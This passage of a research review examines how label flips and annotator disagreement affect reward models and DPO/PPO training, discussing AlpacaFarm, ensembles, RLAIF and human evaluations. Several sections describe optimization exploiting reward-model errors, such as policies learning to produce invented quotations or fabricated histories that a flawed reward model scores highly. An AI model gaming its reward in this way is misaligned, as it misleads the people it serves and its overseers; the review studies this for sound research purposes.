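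Flipping labels seems to do more harm than losing an equivalent amount of data. At a 30% flip rate, HH-RLHF's labels should be worth at most 16% as many unflipped labels, and the four reward models kept only 79% to 93% of their accuracy. The models may have memorized some of the wrong labels.

Performance also declines slowly at first and then steeply when the labels train a language model directly. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model to label pairs of summaries and pairs of chat responses. They added errors at rates from 5% to 50%, trained a 770-million-parameter model on the labels with DPO, and used the gold model to compare its outputs with those from before DPO. Below a 30% error rate, ten more percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than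 ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45%, with a win rate above one half, but made it worse at 50%, where the labels were completely random.

Gao, Alon and Metzler also compared uniform flips with two kinds of error that are more common on close pairs: those from sampling labels with a Bradley-Terry model, and those from random errors in the gold model's scores. All three did similar harm at the same overall rate. A stronger KL penalty did not undo the harm and sometimes increased it. These results come from ordinary DPO runs and don't show whether flips change the point at which further optimization starts to lower quality.

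There is also a theoretical account of why accuracy survives. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025), Im and Li analyze DPO and related methods on data that fall into two clusters, one for each preferred answer. If the clusters are well separated, the model's error rate on new examples stays close to zero as long as

$$e \le \tfrac{1}{2} - C\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

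where $N$ is the number of labels and $C$ depends on how tightly the data cluster. Rearranging this gives $N(1-2e)^2 \ge 4C^2 \log N$. The left side is the number of unflipped labels that the flipped ones are worth near an even split, so the theorem amounts to a minimum for that number. Data that overlap more need more labels. Im and Li found in experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that the rate at which accuracy fell also depended on how the data were distributed.

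The theorem assumes that new examples come from the same two clusters as the training data. This is reasonable for a held-out test set, but optimizing against a reward model may produce responses unlike the training data.

### Rare mistakes that optimization finds

Less accurate scores would normally make best-of-n improve more slowly as n grows. Quality falls only if the reward model gives its highest scores to worse responses. A few such mistakes are enough, and label flips make them more likely.

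Suppose one response in 1,000 contains an invented quotation, and annotators prefer the other response 80% of the time. Among 10,000 training pairs, about 20 will pair a response that has an invented quotation with one that doesn't. Without flips, the chance that most of those 20 labels favor the invented quotation is 0.06%. If 25% of labels are flipped at random, the labels favor the other response only 65% of the time, and the chance rises to 5.3%. Responses have many such rare features, so a reward model trained on flipped labels will probably learn the opposite of what annotators prefer for a few of them.

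Suppose the reward model has learned to score an invented quotation above everything else. Only about one random pair in 500 contains one, so accuracy on a test set falls by at most 0.2 percentage points. Best-of-16 returns an invented quotation 1.6% of the time, which judges would hardly notice, but best-of-1,024 returns one 64% of the time. PPO could do worse, because it can make invented quotations more probable, while best-of-n only selects from the samples it is given. Real reward models don't learn each feature separately, so these numbers only illustrate how a mistake can barely change test accuracy and still appear in most outputs after heavy optimization.

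Coste and colleagues provide the best direct evidence that flips work this way. They trained five reward models on identical labels and measured how much the models disagreed during PPO. The disagreement started small without flips and much higher with 25% of the labels flipped. With those flips, it grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximized the average of the five scores. Training was moving toward responses that at least one reward model overrated. When the training objective also penalized disagreement, the disagreement grew by only about 20%.

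A reward model can also fail on unfamiliar responses without any flips, so flips would add to an existing problem. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, sorted the responses generated during reinforcement learning by whether every token could plausibly appear at that point in the reward model's training data. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving familiar responses, about the same as on its test set, but on only 58.1% of those involving unfamiliar responses. Unfamiliar responses became more common as training went on.

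Researchers usually compare the trained reward model's average score with the gold model's. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) similarly argue, in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, that this can hide differences among the highest-scoring responses, where errors influence training most. When they compared the full distributions of scores, the two distributions first grew more alike, then less alike, as the policy moved further from its starting point.

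### How a fixed flip rate became a standard setting

Coste and colleagues found a reason to prefer some methods of combining reward models over others only when they flipped some of the labels. They tested three ways of combining the five reward models: averaging the scores, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement. Without flips, all three avoided a decline under best-of-n and improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model. With flips, the improvement reached about 75%, but averaging led to overoptimization while the other two methods still prevented it. Averaging probably failed because all five reward models had learned from the same wrong labels.

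In PPO runs with flipped labels, a KL penalty of 0.2 was needed to stop the decline with a single reward model, but 0.01 was enough with the two cautious ensembles.

Coste and colleagues justify flipping 25% of labels by noting that human annotators typically agree with one another 60% to 75% of the time. But if two labels of the same pair each have a 25% chance of being wrong, they disagree 37.5% of the time. A flip rate of about 15% would make them disagree 25% of the time.

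The same flip rate also adds different amounts of noise in different experiments. A gold model's labels don't vary without flips, and with 25% flips they would score about 0.33 on AlpacaFarm's measure of annotator variance, close to the 0.35 measured for its crowdworkers. AlpacaFarm added its flips to labels from 13 annotators who already disagreed, which took the noisy pool to 0.43, further from the crowdworkers' score.

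Later studies included label flips as a standard part of the setup. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) flipped 25% of labels "to more closely model real-world data distributions". It reproduced the rise and fall in gold score under PPO, then showed that one reward model with three output layers prevented the fall about as well as three separate models. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) flipped 30% of AlpacaFarm's labels to test a version of DPO that gives less weight to unreliable tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with this version won 67.6% of comparisons with the starting model, against 56.8% for one trained with ordinary DPO.

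Zhu and colleagues also varied the kind of error, using HH-RLHF labels with a 40% error rate. Ordinary DPO did about equally well with uniform flips and with errors concentrated on close pairs, winning 53.4% and 53.5% of comparisons, which agrees with Gao, Alon and Metzler's finding. The seven methods designed for noisy labels all did worse when the errors were concentrated on close pairs, by 2.8 to 3.5 percentage points. The evaluation used only 100 prompts, so any one of these differences could be due to chance, and the seven results aren't independent because the methods shared the same prompts. Still, tests with uniform flips may overstate how well these methods handle human error.

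The studies differ in what they use as the true judge:

| Study | Flip rate | Judge of the finished models |
|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | 0% and 25% | AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on crowdworkers' labels |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 25% | a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model |
| Wolf and colleagues | none | the same AlpacaFarm reward model |
| Dai and colleagues | none in the main experiments | an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on UltraFeedback |
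| Zhu and colleagues | 20% to 40% | a large preference model, a safety classifier and GPT-4 |

None of these five studies uses human judges in its main experiments. AlpacaFarm's reward model derives from human choices, but Dai and colleagues trained their gold model on UltraFeedback's synthetic preference labels. They acknowledge that human preferences vary more than a model's and call for validation in real settings, but their own attempt at a realistic setting uses a language model to imitate people.

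A reward model trained on human labels is also a doubtful substitute for people when optimization goes far. The crowdworkers compared responses from AlpacaFarm's SFT model. Wolf and colleagues used the resulting reward model as the gold model to score a 410-million-parameter model during 6,000 steps of PPO, when its responses could be very different from those the crowdworkers had seen. They found that repeatedly collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model reduced overoptimization, especially when they trained it on the labels from all rounds together. That finding depends on the gold model being right about heavily optimized responses. Reward models of this kind can be wrong about such responses. In AlpacaFarm's own human experiment, PPO against a reward model trained on the crowdworkers' labels lowered the human win rate after 40 to 80 steps.

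Automatic judges can miss failures that a human reader would see. In one example that Zhu and colleagues present as a success, a user asks how to take their sister for a walk by the river and push her in. The trained model ignores the question and chats about Mother's Day, two job-hunting sons and a trip to a winery. The safety classifier correctly counts this response as harmless, but a human judge would probably also notice that it makes no sense as an answer.

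At AlpacaFarm's price of $242 per model, a small human check comparing a single reward model with an ensemble at three levels of optimization would have cost only $1,452.

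## Whether human disagreement resembles random flipping

Flipping labels at one fixed rate treats human disagreement as carelessness that is equally likely on every pair. People do make careless mistakes, but they also disagree because some comparisons are close and their tastes differ. AlpacaFarm's figures suggest that its 25% flip rate is about twice the rate needed to match the crowdworkers' variability. Disagreement clearly concentrates on particular items in other labeling tasks, but the evidence on preference labels is weaker. Random flips are still useful for some purposes.

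### Four sources of disagreement

Someone who misreads a response or clicks the wrong button makes a slip, and would probably answer differently the next time. Differences between people can also be stable, as when one person always prefers short responses and another always prefers detail. In a close call, the two responses are so similar in quality that the same person could choose either. A shared systematic error is a mistake that most people make, such as trusting a confident but false answer. Because this kind of error makes people agree with one another, it can be detected only when someone outside the group, such as an expert with time to check, labels the same pair.

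*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on annotator disagreement and traces it to the text, the task and the annotator. Moral values, for example, affect judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does. Fatigue changes people's answers over time, and unclear guidelines increase inconsistency. Demographic background matters less in tasks such as judging how similar two words are.

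The same amount of disagreement can come from different causes. Suppose 100 people each label two pairs of responses. In the easy pair, one response answers the question and the other ignores it. In the hard pair, one is brief and the other is detailed.

| Cause of disagreement | Easy pair (relevant–irrelevant) | Hard pair (brief–detailed) | How often one person's answer changes on a second try |
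|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone slips 20% of the time | 80–20 | 80–20 | 32% on both pairs |
| The hard pair is a close call | 100–0 | 60–40 | 0% on the easy pair, 48% on the hard one |
| 40 people always prefer detail | 100–0 | 60–40 | 0% on both pairs |
| Everyone misses the same mistake in the detailed response, and slips 20% of the time | 80–20 | 20–80 | 32% on both pairs |

In every row, 40 of the 200 labels go against the majority. Uniform flips can reproduce slips exactly if they reverse 20% of the labels from an annotator that always picks the relevant response and the brief one. For the close call and the difference in taste, a 20% flip rate gives the right total disagreement but puts too much of it on the easy pair and too little on the hard one. No flip rate below 50% can reproduce the shared mistake, because such flips don't change which response is more popular.

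A reward model would also learn different score gaps from these patterns. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an 80–20 split on both pairs gives each a gap of 1.39 points, so relevance and brevity seem equally important. With a 60–40 split on the hard pair, the gap for brevity is only 0.41, while the gap for relevance is as wide as the model allows. Best-of-n would then be far more likely to choose a longer, more relevant response over a shorter, less relevant one.

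Vote counts are the same whether annotators disagree because the choice is close or because they have lasting differences in taste, so only a second round of labels from the same people would distinguish the two.

### A flip rate that would match the crowdworkers

AlpacaFarm's variance figures allow a rough estimate of how many flips it would take to match people. Dubois and colleagues did not publish this calculation, which assumes that every pair is equally hard and that annotators err independently. Let $a$ be the probability that an annotator picks the better response. The majority of three annotators is then right with probability $m = 3a^2 - 2a^3$. A fourth label differs from that majority when exactly one of the two is right, so the variance is

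$$V = a(1-m) + (1-a)m$$

If annotators are right 80% of the time, $m$ is 0.896 and the variance is 0.26, the figure measured for the evaluation pool. A flip rate of $e$ lowers $a$ from 0.8 to $0.8 - 0.6e$, which gives:

| Flip rate | Labels that favor the better response | Variance | Did best-of-n decline in AlpacaFarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0.26 | no |
| 11–12% | 73% | 0.35, as for people | not tested |
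| 17.5% | 70% | 0.39 | no |
| 25% | 65% | 0.43 | yes |
| 35% | 59% | 0.48 | yes |

The calculation reproduces the noisy pool's measured variance of 0.43, but this is little evidence that all pairs are equally hard. If the pool agreed completely on about half the pairs and split evenly on the rest, flipping 25% of labels would still give a variance of 0.42. A flip rate of about 15% would then match the human annotators. Under either assumption, the matching rate is below 17.5%, a rate at which the simulator still showed no decline. Uniform noise is therefore unlikely to fully explain overoptimization with human labels, although both the human curves and the flip-rate tests are based on few models.

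Data on how often people contradict themselves also suggest a lower flip rate. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If that means two answers to the same question differ a quarter of the time, the flip rate is only about 15%, since either answer could be the flipped one. Flips at that rate would produce a variance of about 0.19, a little over half the crowdworkers' 0.35. Random flipping could account for even less of the variance, because people also change their answers on close calls. AlpacaFarm's workers did a different task, so they may have been more or less consistent.

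AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers also marked some close calls themselves, choosing "slightly better" for about 18% of labels. Even if people had split evenly on all of those pairs, this would account for only 0.09 of the variance, and about 24% of labels on the remaining pairs would still have to go against the more popular response. Many close calls probably went unmarked, since the guidelines discouraged answering "slightly better". But some of the disagreement probably involved pairs where each worker saw a clear winner, which suggests slips or differences in taste.

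### Disagreement concentrates on certain items

The best recent evidence on where people disagree comes from political science. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated yes-or-no labeling tasks from 14 published studies, such as deciding whether a text concerns taxes. The three researchers labeled 100 texts per study without conferring, and 13 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labeled the same texts with the same instructions.

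The models disagreed much more on texts that had divided the three people. Nakamura and colleagues measured this as $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that answered yes, so 0 means all models agreed and 0.5 means an even split. In the seven studies where people agreed most, the average was 0.075 on texts where all three people agreed and 0.250 on the others. In the other seven studies, it was 0.085 and 0.239. With 13 models, 0.075 corresponds to one dissenter on every second text, and 0.25 to about two dissenters on each text.

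In the seven higher-agreement studies, the models matched a third person on about 89% of texts when the other two people agreed, but on 66% when they didn't. If everyone made random slips at the same rate on every text, these two rates would be equal, because a disagreement between two people wouldn't help predict how anyone else would answer.

Clearer instructions reduced the disagreement too. For one study, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the guidelines with sharper definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Better definitions wouldn't prevent wrong clicks, so much of the original disagreement must have come from how people interpreted the task. AlpacaFarm left even more to interpretation by instructing workers to rely partly on their own preferences.

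The 165 crowd workers in the study are closer to AlpacaFarm's labelers. They also disagreed more on the texts that divided the three researchers, but they agreed with the researchers less than most of the models did, on both easier and harder tasks. Crowd workers may therefore combine general carelessness with extra disagreement on ambiguous items, and uniform flips could imitate only the carelessness. However, the study's questions about political texts had defined categories, and it included no choices between chatbot responses.

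### Estimates of noise in preference datasets

For preference data, researchers more often assume that noise depends on the item than measure whether it does. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. To estimate how many labels are wrong, they used Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions. It flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, 48% in SHP (preferences between Reddit comments), and 3.6% in HelpSteer (human ratings of chatbot responses).

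The wide range probably reflects the datasets' formats as much as the people who labeled them. HelpSteer contains ratings of each response on a scale, while HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses people preferred. Pan and colleagues' reward models score one response at a time. If the noise check did the same, a good response that lost to an even better one could look mislabeled even though the comparison was correct. Im and Li cite two other studies that estimate noise in HH-RLHF at above 25%. These totals don't show whether errors concentrate on certain pairs, and a label that conflicts with a model's prediction could reflect either a mistake or the labeler's unusual taste.

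### Predicting which pairs divide people

Instead of flipping labels uniformly, a simulator could predict how people would split on each pair. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), Ni, Fan and colleagues tested whether language models can predict such splits for hate speech, emotions in online comments, and chatbot preferences in the HelpSteer2 dataset. They note that earlier analyses attribute most disagreement in language tasks to systematic causes such as ambiguity, rather than carelessness.

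One way to get a prediction was to ask the model directly what share of people would give a certain label. The other was to ask for the most likely human label ten times, with some randomness in sampling, and count the answers. Asking for a share matched human disagreement better in at least 92% of 120 comparisons on every measure used, while repeated sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label. This is a problem for simulators that rely on sampling for variety, as AlpacaFarm's pool partly does, because repeated samples mostly return the model's best guess.

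Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models of the DeepSeek-R1 family, which were trained on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. On items where people were sharply divided, the reasoning models predicted better in only 18% of 50 comparisons. Forcing them to reason for longer rarely helped. Ordinary models, however, usually improved when the prompt asked them to think step by step, so the problem seems to come from the training rather than from reasoning itself.

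A closer look at 40 hate-speech and emotion items suggests why. In 85% of cases, the reasoning model focused on the written guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model considered people with different backgrounds. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change when models estimated what share of a group would find a comment toxic. With reasoning on, the models tended to apply a definition of toxicity instead of estimating how people would react.

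Every type of model was poor at predicting disagreement about chatbot preferences. The best correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.23 on a random sample from HelpSteer2. Ni and colleagues also selected 200 pairs on which between a third and half of the annotators had dissented from the majority. The best language model's predictions for these pairs were off by an average of 18 percentage points, while always answering "50%" would have been off by at most 17. That answer would do badly on ordinary pairs, but the comparison shows how often the models predicted agreement where people were divided.

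Small models trained on human labels did no better at identifying which preference pairs would cause disagreement. Their correlations were 0.003 and 0.020 on HelpSteer2, compared with 0.43 and 0.55 on hate speech. This is the best evidence here for random flips, because mistakes that were equally likely on every pair would be impossible to predict. But each pair had only a handful of annotators, so disagreement was measured imprecisely, which would lower the correlations even if some pairs were much harder than others.

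### What temperature and different models add

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to make a language model's answers vary, but the added variety may have little value. Amin and colleagues tested this with 120 online comments, each rated by at least 50 people from the group in question. They describe the expected squared error of an average over $k$ estimates as

$$\mu^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}$$

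where $\mu$ is the bias, $V$ is the variance of one estimate and $\gamma$ is the correlation between the errors of different estimates. Averaging more estimates shrinks only the last term. A higher temperature mainly spreads a model's answers around the same biased average, and Amin and colleagues found that it reduced the error very little. Combining models from different companies brought a consistent but modest improvement, and the combination was often still less accurate than the best single model.

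The study also compared models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training cut the variance of the estimates about tenfold and generally increased their bias. The study measured only how accurately models estimate a group's average opinion, so it doesn't directly test whether simulated annotators disagree with one another as people do.

AlpacaFarm's results are consistent with this, since most of the variation in its pool of simulated annotators came from differences between the underlying models. Nakamura and colleagues' models disagreed most where people did, which suggests that differences between models could produce disagreement on the same items that divide people. The disagreement already in AlpacaFarm's pool may therefore be more humanlike than the random flips added to it. AlpacaFarm reports only total variance, but its four human and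 four simulated labels per pair would be enough to check whether both groups split on the same pairs.

### Simple noise or modeled disagreement

Uniform flips are practical because a single number describes them, other researchers can reproduce them exactly, and they take little compute. They are also enough to produce overoptimization.

Some theoretical support exists for ignoring which comparisons the noise affects. Im and Li extended their analysis of uniform flips to labels that become less predictable as two responses get closer in quality. They converted this noise into an equivalent flip rate and obtained nearly the same guarantee, and the difference is negligible in models as large as Llama. Like their main result, this guarantee does not cover the unusual responses that best-of-n and PPO can find.

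The kind of noise matters more when researchers compare methods for handling disagreement. Many of the older methods that Xu and Jurgens describe assume that each item has one correct label and that disagreement is error. A simulator with uniform flips satisfies this assumption, so these methods will look better than they might with people. Newer methods learn each annotator's tendencies, but there are none to learn when the flips are random.

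Pan and colleagues' own method has a similar weakness. It ignores labels that conflict with those on similar texts, and it did well in tests where they had flipped the labels artificially. But it could treat a consistent minority view as error, such as that of the 40 people in the earlier example who always prefer detail. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may perform poorly when noise follows a systematic pattern.

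Modeling disagreement helps only if the model is right, and predictions of disagreement about chatbot responses are still poor. A simulator that puts disagreement on the wrong pairs could mislead researchers more than one with plainly artificial noise. For now, uniform flips are better for testing how fragile a training method is, if researchers try several rates, including some near 12%. They are poor for predicting how far researchers can optimize against human labels, or for comparing methods that treat disagreement as information.

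Having people label the same pairs twice would show how much of their disagreement is random. It would cost $1,200 at AlpacaFarm's rates for four people to each label 500 pairs twice, some weeks apart. People would change their own answers because of both slips and close calls, and the close calls would be the pairs on which several people changed their answers. Differences between people that persisted across both rounds would reflect taste. Experts would have to check some of the same pairs to detect mistakes that people shared.

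## How people judge models trained on simulated labels

Dubois and colleagues had crowdworkers score two PPO models, one trained on the noisy pool's simulated labels and the other on the single GPT-4 annotator's. The crowdworkers preferred the GPT-4-trained model to the SFT model it started from. They found no improvement in the pool-trained model, although the simulator had scored it about ten points above SFT. A simulator can still be useful for research even if nobody would want to use the models trained on its labels.

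### Human scores for simulator-trained models

Crowdworkers compared each model's responses with Davinci003's, as in the main experiment:

| Model | Source of training labels | Human win rate | Difference from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | people | 55% | +11 |
| Best-of-16 | people | 51% | +7 |
| PPO | single GPT-4 annotator | 50% | +6 |
| SFT 10k | none | 44% | 0 |
| PPO | noisy pool | 43% | −1 |

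A difference between two models is unlikely to be due to chance if it exceeds about five points. The pool-trained model is therefore indistinguishable from SFT, while the GPT-4-trained model is probably better than both. The five-point gap between the models trained on GPT-4's labels and on human labels is borderline. The GPT-4-trained model did about as well as best-of-16 with human labels.

### Right about the method but wrong about the model

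The ranking experiment and this one test different things. Suppose we measure PPO's gain over SFT for each combination of training labels and judge:

| Labels used to train PPO | Evaluation pool as judge | People as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy pool | +10.1 | about −1 |
| People | not reported | +10.8 |

AlpacaFarm's ranking result compares gains of +10.1 and +10.8 from two different PPO models, each judged by the kind of annotator whose labels it was trained on. The gains are similar because PPO is good at producing whatever its reward model scores highly. The transfer test keeps the pool-trained model and changes only the judge, and the gain disappears.

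For example, suppose the pool and people both favor useful detail, but the pool also favors a cheerful closing paragraph that people find tiresome. In simulation, PPO adds more detail and more cheerful closings than the other methods, so the pool ranks it first. With human labels, PPO adds only the detail, and people rank it first too. But if people read the responses of the pool-trained model, the closings could cancel the benefit of the detail. In that case, the simulation would have identified the right method but produced a model that people don't want.

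The table lacks the evaluation pool's score for the human-trained PPO model, which would help test this explanation. If the pool also gave that model a gain of about ten points, that would show the pool can detect improvements that people value, and the problem would be whatever else PPO learned from the pool's labels. Scoring the model with the pool would cost about $10.

### Why people saw no gain

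Random errors in the noisy pool's labels may have made the model worse than it could have been, but they don't explain why the two judges disagree about it. Eight of the pool's 13 annotators run on models weaker than GPT-4, and the label flips remove much of the information that remains. But random errors should reduce the gain whichever judge is used. The model gained ten points when the evaluation pool judged it, so the reward model had learned plenty about what that pool prefers.

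If the training and evaluation pools share errors, that would explain the disagreement, because PPO can exploit those errors without losing points in simulation. The published answers to a question about who made Berlin may be an example. The SFT model credited the German people in one sentence, while the pool-trained model wrote a long history that falsely claimed the Romans conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinium". A language model that rewards detail might prefer the longer answer. But the human-trained model also made things up, so a few examples can't show that fabrication caused the judges to disagree.

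Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of SFT baseline, since the ranking experiment showed that the pool and people also disagreed about which SFT model was better. Measured from SFT 52k instead of SFT 10k, PPO's gain is 7.6 points with the pool and about 2 with people. The gap between the judges then shrinks from about 11 points to about 5, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. The gain with people is small from either baseline, but the size of the simulator's error is uncertain.

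The stopping point is another possible cause. Dubois and colleagues tested the pool-trained model after 40 steps, which they describe as its best version, and chose its weak KL penalty in simulation too. People might have preferred the model after 10 or 20 steps, when it had learned fewer of the preferences peculiar to the pool. People scored only one version, so we can't tell whether the model was never good or had become worse by step 40.

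The GPT-4-trained model differs from the pool-trained one in several ways, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of any one difference. Its labels came from a stronger model with one prompt instead of 13 and had no flips, and its training stopped after 30 steps. To separate these effects, people would have to score a PPO model trained on the pool's labels without flips and another trained on GPT-4's labels with flips.

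### Is there a trade-off between realism and quality?

Dubois and colleagues conclude that simulators that reproduce overoptimization more faithfully "train objectively worse models". They recommend using the noisy pool to choose between methods and a single consistent annotator to train a model for deployment.

That is sensible advice for anyone choosing between these two annotators, but the comparison is thin evidence for a general trade-off between realism and quality. It uses one base model of 7 billion parameters, one training method, and one scored version of each model. It also covers only two annotators, and any two that differ in both realism and quality will show either a trade-off or its opposite.

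The human labels in the same experiment also show that realism can't be what made the pool-trained model worse. They are perfectly realistic by definition, and although they led to overoptimization, the model trained on them was the best. A simulator that reproduced them exactly would have done equally well. The more likely cause is that AlpacaFarm achieved realism by using weaker annotators and adding errors that people did not make. With 100,000 labels instead of 10,000, the random flips might have done much less harm.

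### When people rated AI labels as highly as human ones

People have judged the models from another experiment much more favorably. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They took existing human preference datasets for summarization, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, and had the language model PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each reward model to train a copy of a much smaller PaLM 2 model.

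Lee and colleagues wanted good labels, so they removed noise where AlpacaFarm adds it. Their LLM labeler usually reasoned about the two responses before judging them. They showed it each pair in both orders, averaged the results, and kept its uncertainty as a probability instead of forcing a choice.

Human evaluators then ranked the finished models' responses without knowing which model had written which. Because both trained models wrote longer summaries than SFT, Lee and colleagues also estimated what the win rates would have been at equal length:

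| Comparison | Summarization | At equal length | Helpful dialogue | At equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels over SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels over SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels over human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

For harmless dialogue, evaluators judged each response separately. They rated 88% of responses harmless from the model trained on AI labels, 76% from the model trained on human labels, and 64% from the SFT model.

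These results show that AI labels can train a model that people like, without human labels for the task. Several differences could explain why AlpacaFarm's pool did not. Lee and colleagues used one strong labeler, flipped no labels, and had at least 40,000 pairs per task. Their human labels came from datasets collected by OpenAI and Anthropic, so their evaluators probably had not supplied those labels. AlpacaFarm may have used the same workers to label the training data and evaluate the models.

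### Equal quality from different labels

PaLM 2 does not appear to label responses as people do. On helpful dialogue, its best prompt matched the human label only 69% of the time, even though the model trained on its labels tied with the one trained on human labels. The harmlessness result is even clearer evidence of a difference, since a labeler that behaved exactly like the human ones would not have produced a model with a harmless rate 12 points higher.

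Lee and colleagues also tried a much worse labeler, the smallest PaLM 2 model. It matched human labels on summarization 63% of the time, against 78% for the large one. When they swapped the order of the two summaries, it chose the same position in 56% of pairs. People still preferred the model trained on its labels to SFT 68% of the time. At equal length, that figure was 59%, the same as with the large labeler. The trained model's quality was therefore a very poor measure of how closely the labels resembled human ones.

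The reward models also differed in accuracy. The one trained on human labels matched held-out human preferences for summarization 79.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on AI labels. A simpler labeling prompt produced a more accurate AI-trained reward model, at 77.9%, but evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained with the less accurate AI-trained reward model 59% of the time. This comparison covers only two training runs, but it suggests that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the model trained with it.

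Two models can also tie because each is better on half of the inputs. When Lee and colleagues read the summaries, they noticed that the model trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as an author's age, while the model trained on AI labels wrote more run-on sentences. Blind ratings of 70 examples showed no significant difference, so these patterns may not be general.

The experiment also provides little evidence about overoptimization. For each model, Lee and colleagues picked four versions with high reward scores, had a language model compare them with SFT, then read about a dozen responses themselves and kept the best version. This is a reasonable way to get a good model, but it would have hidden the difference if quality had started to fall much earlier with one set of labels than with the other. They also used only one reinforcement learning algorithm, so we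 can't tell from the results whether AI labels would rank several methods correctly.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies that compare the two sources of labels mostly use language models as judges. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained models with DPO on either GPT-4o's labels or the original human labels, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the results with SFT. On Reddit summaries, the win rates were nearly equal, at 59.2% with GPT-4o's labels and 60.2% with human ones. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, GPT-4o's labels produced no gain over SFT, with a win rate of 49.2%, compared with 55.7% for human labels. This suggests that simulated labels can fail to improve a model even when nobody has added noise by flipping them.

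Xu and colleagues also used a reward model to find GPT-4o's likely mistakes and replaced about 6% of the dialogue labels with human ones. After they retrained the reward model and relabeled the dataset with it, the win rate rose to 58.1%, higher than with only human labels.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) instead compared human and synthetic data at equal budgets, pricing a human-labeled example at $1.30 and a synthetic one at one or two cents. Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where both were tested, up to $1,000. For summarization, even $13,000 of human data did not match the synthetic data, and the best win rates for a Llama model were 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data. But language models wrote the synthetic prompts and responses as well as the labels, so the labels alone may not explain the difference.

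The judge here was also a language model, and it could favor the same kinds of output as the model that supplied the labels. Two of the researchers checked its verdicts on 50 comparisons per task. On summarization, the two agreed with each other only 60% of the time, so this check can't establish whether people would see a 13-point advantage.

People have confirmed gains from automatic feedback in some recent work. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used prompted language models to build the rewards for reinforcement learning. In a small blind test, the majority vote of human annotators favored the trained model over its starting point in 50.7% of comparisons, favored the starting point in 8.7%, and was tied in the rest. For the majority vote of four language-model judges, the first two figures were 63.3% and 13.3%. Excluding ties, people favored the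 trained model 85% of the time and the language models favored it 83% of the time. This differs sharply from AlpacaFarm's result, but the test included no model trained on human labels for comparison. *FSPO* (2025) also used real users to test a model trained on synthetic preferences. Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, had people judge models trained on human preferences and used simulated users only as additional judges.

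*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* contains the closest recent comparison with human judges. Its artificial labels came from a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input, rather than from a prompted annotator. Four people compared models trained on these labels with models trained on 50,000 original HH-RLHF labels. They preferred the model trained on the original labels when the training method was DPO, but the one trained on the classifier's labels when it was IPO, a related method. AlpacaFarm's transfer test used only PPO, so it could not show whether the better source of labels depends on the training method.

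## A 2026 experiment that paired 530 people with simulated counterparts

AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators imitate people only as a group. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues gave each of 530 people a simulated counterpart, so they could compare each person's judgments with the simulation's. GPT-4o, which simulated the participants, came close to the human ranking of four models but was poor at predicting individual participants' preferences. Its conversations were also quite unlike theirs.

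### The models and the simulated participants

All the participants had taken part in PRISM in 2023, when 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models and described how they wanted an AI model to behave. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to compare four models:

| Model | How it works | Share of first choices | Average rating compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
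| Personal | Llama 3.1 8B trained on PRISM preferences, with a learned code for each participant | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | the same model trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM preferences together | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted | Llama with the participant's details in its prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

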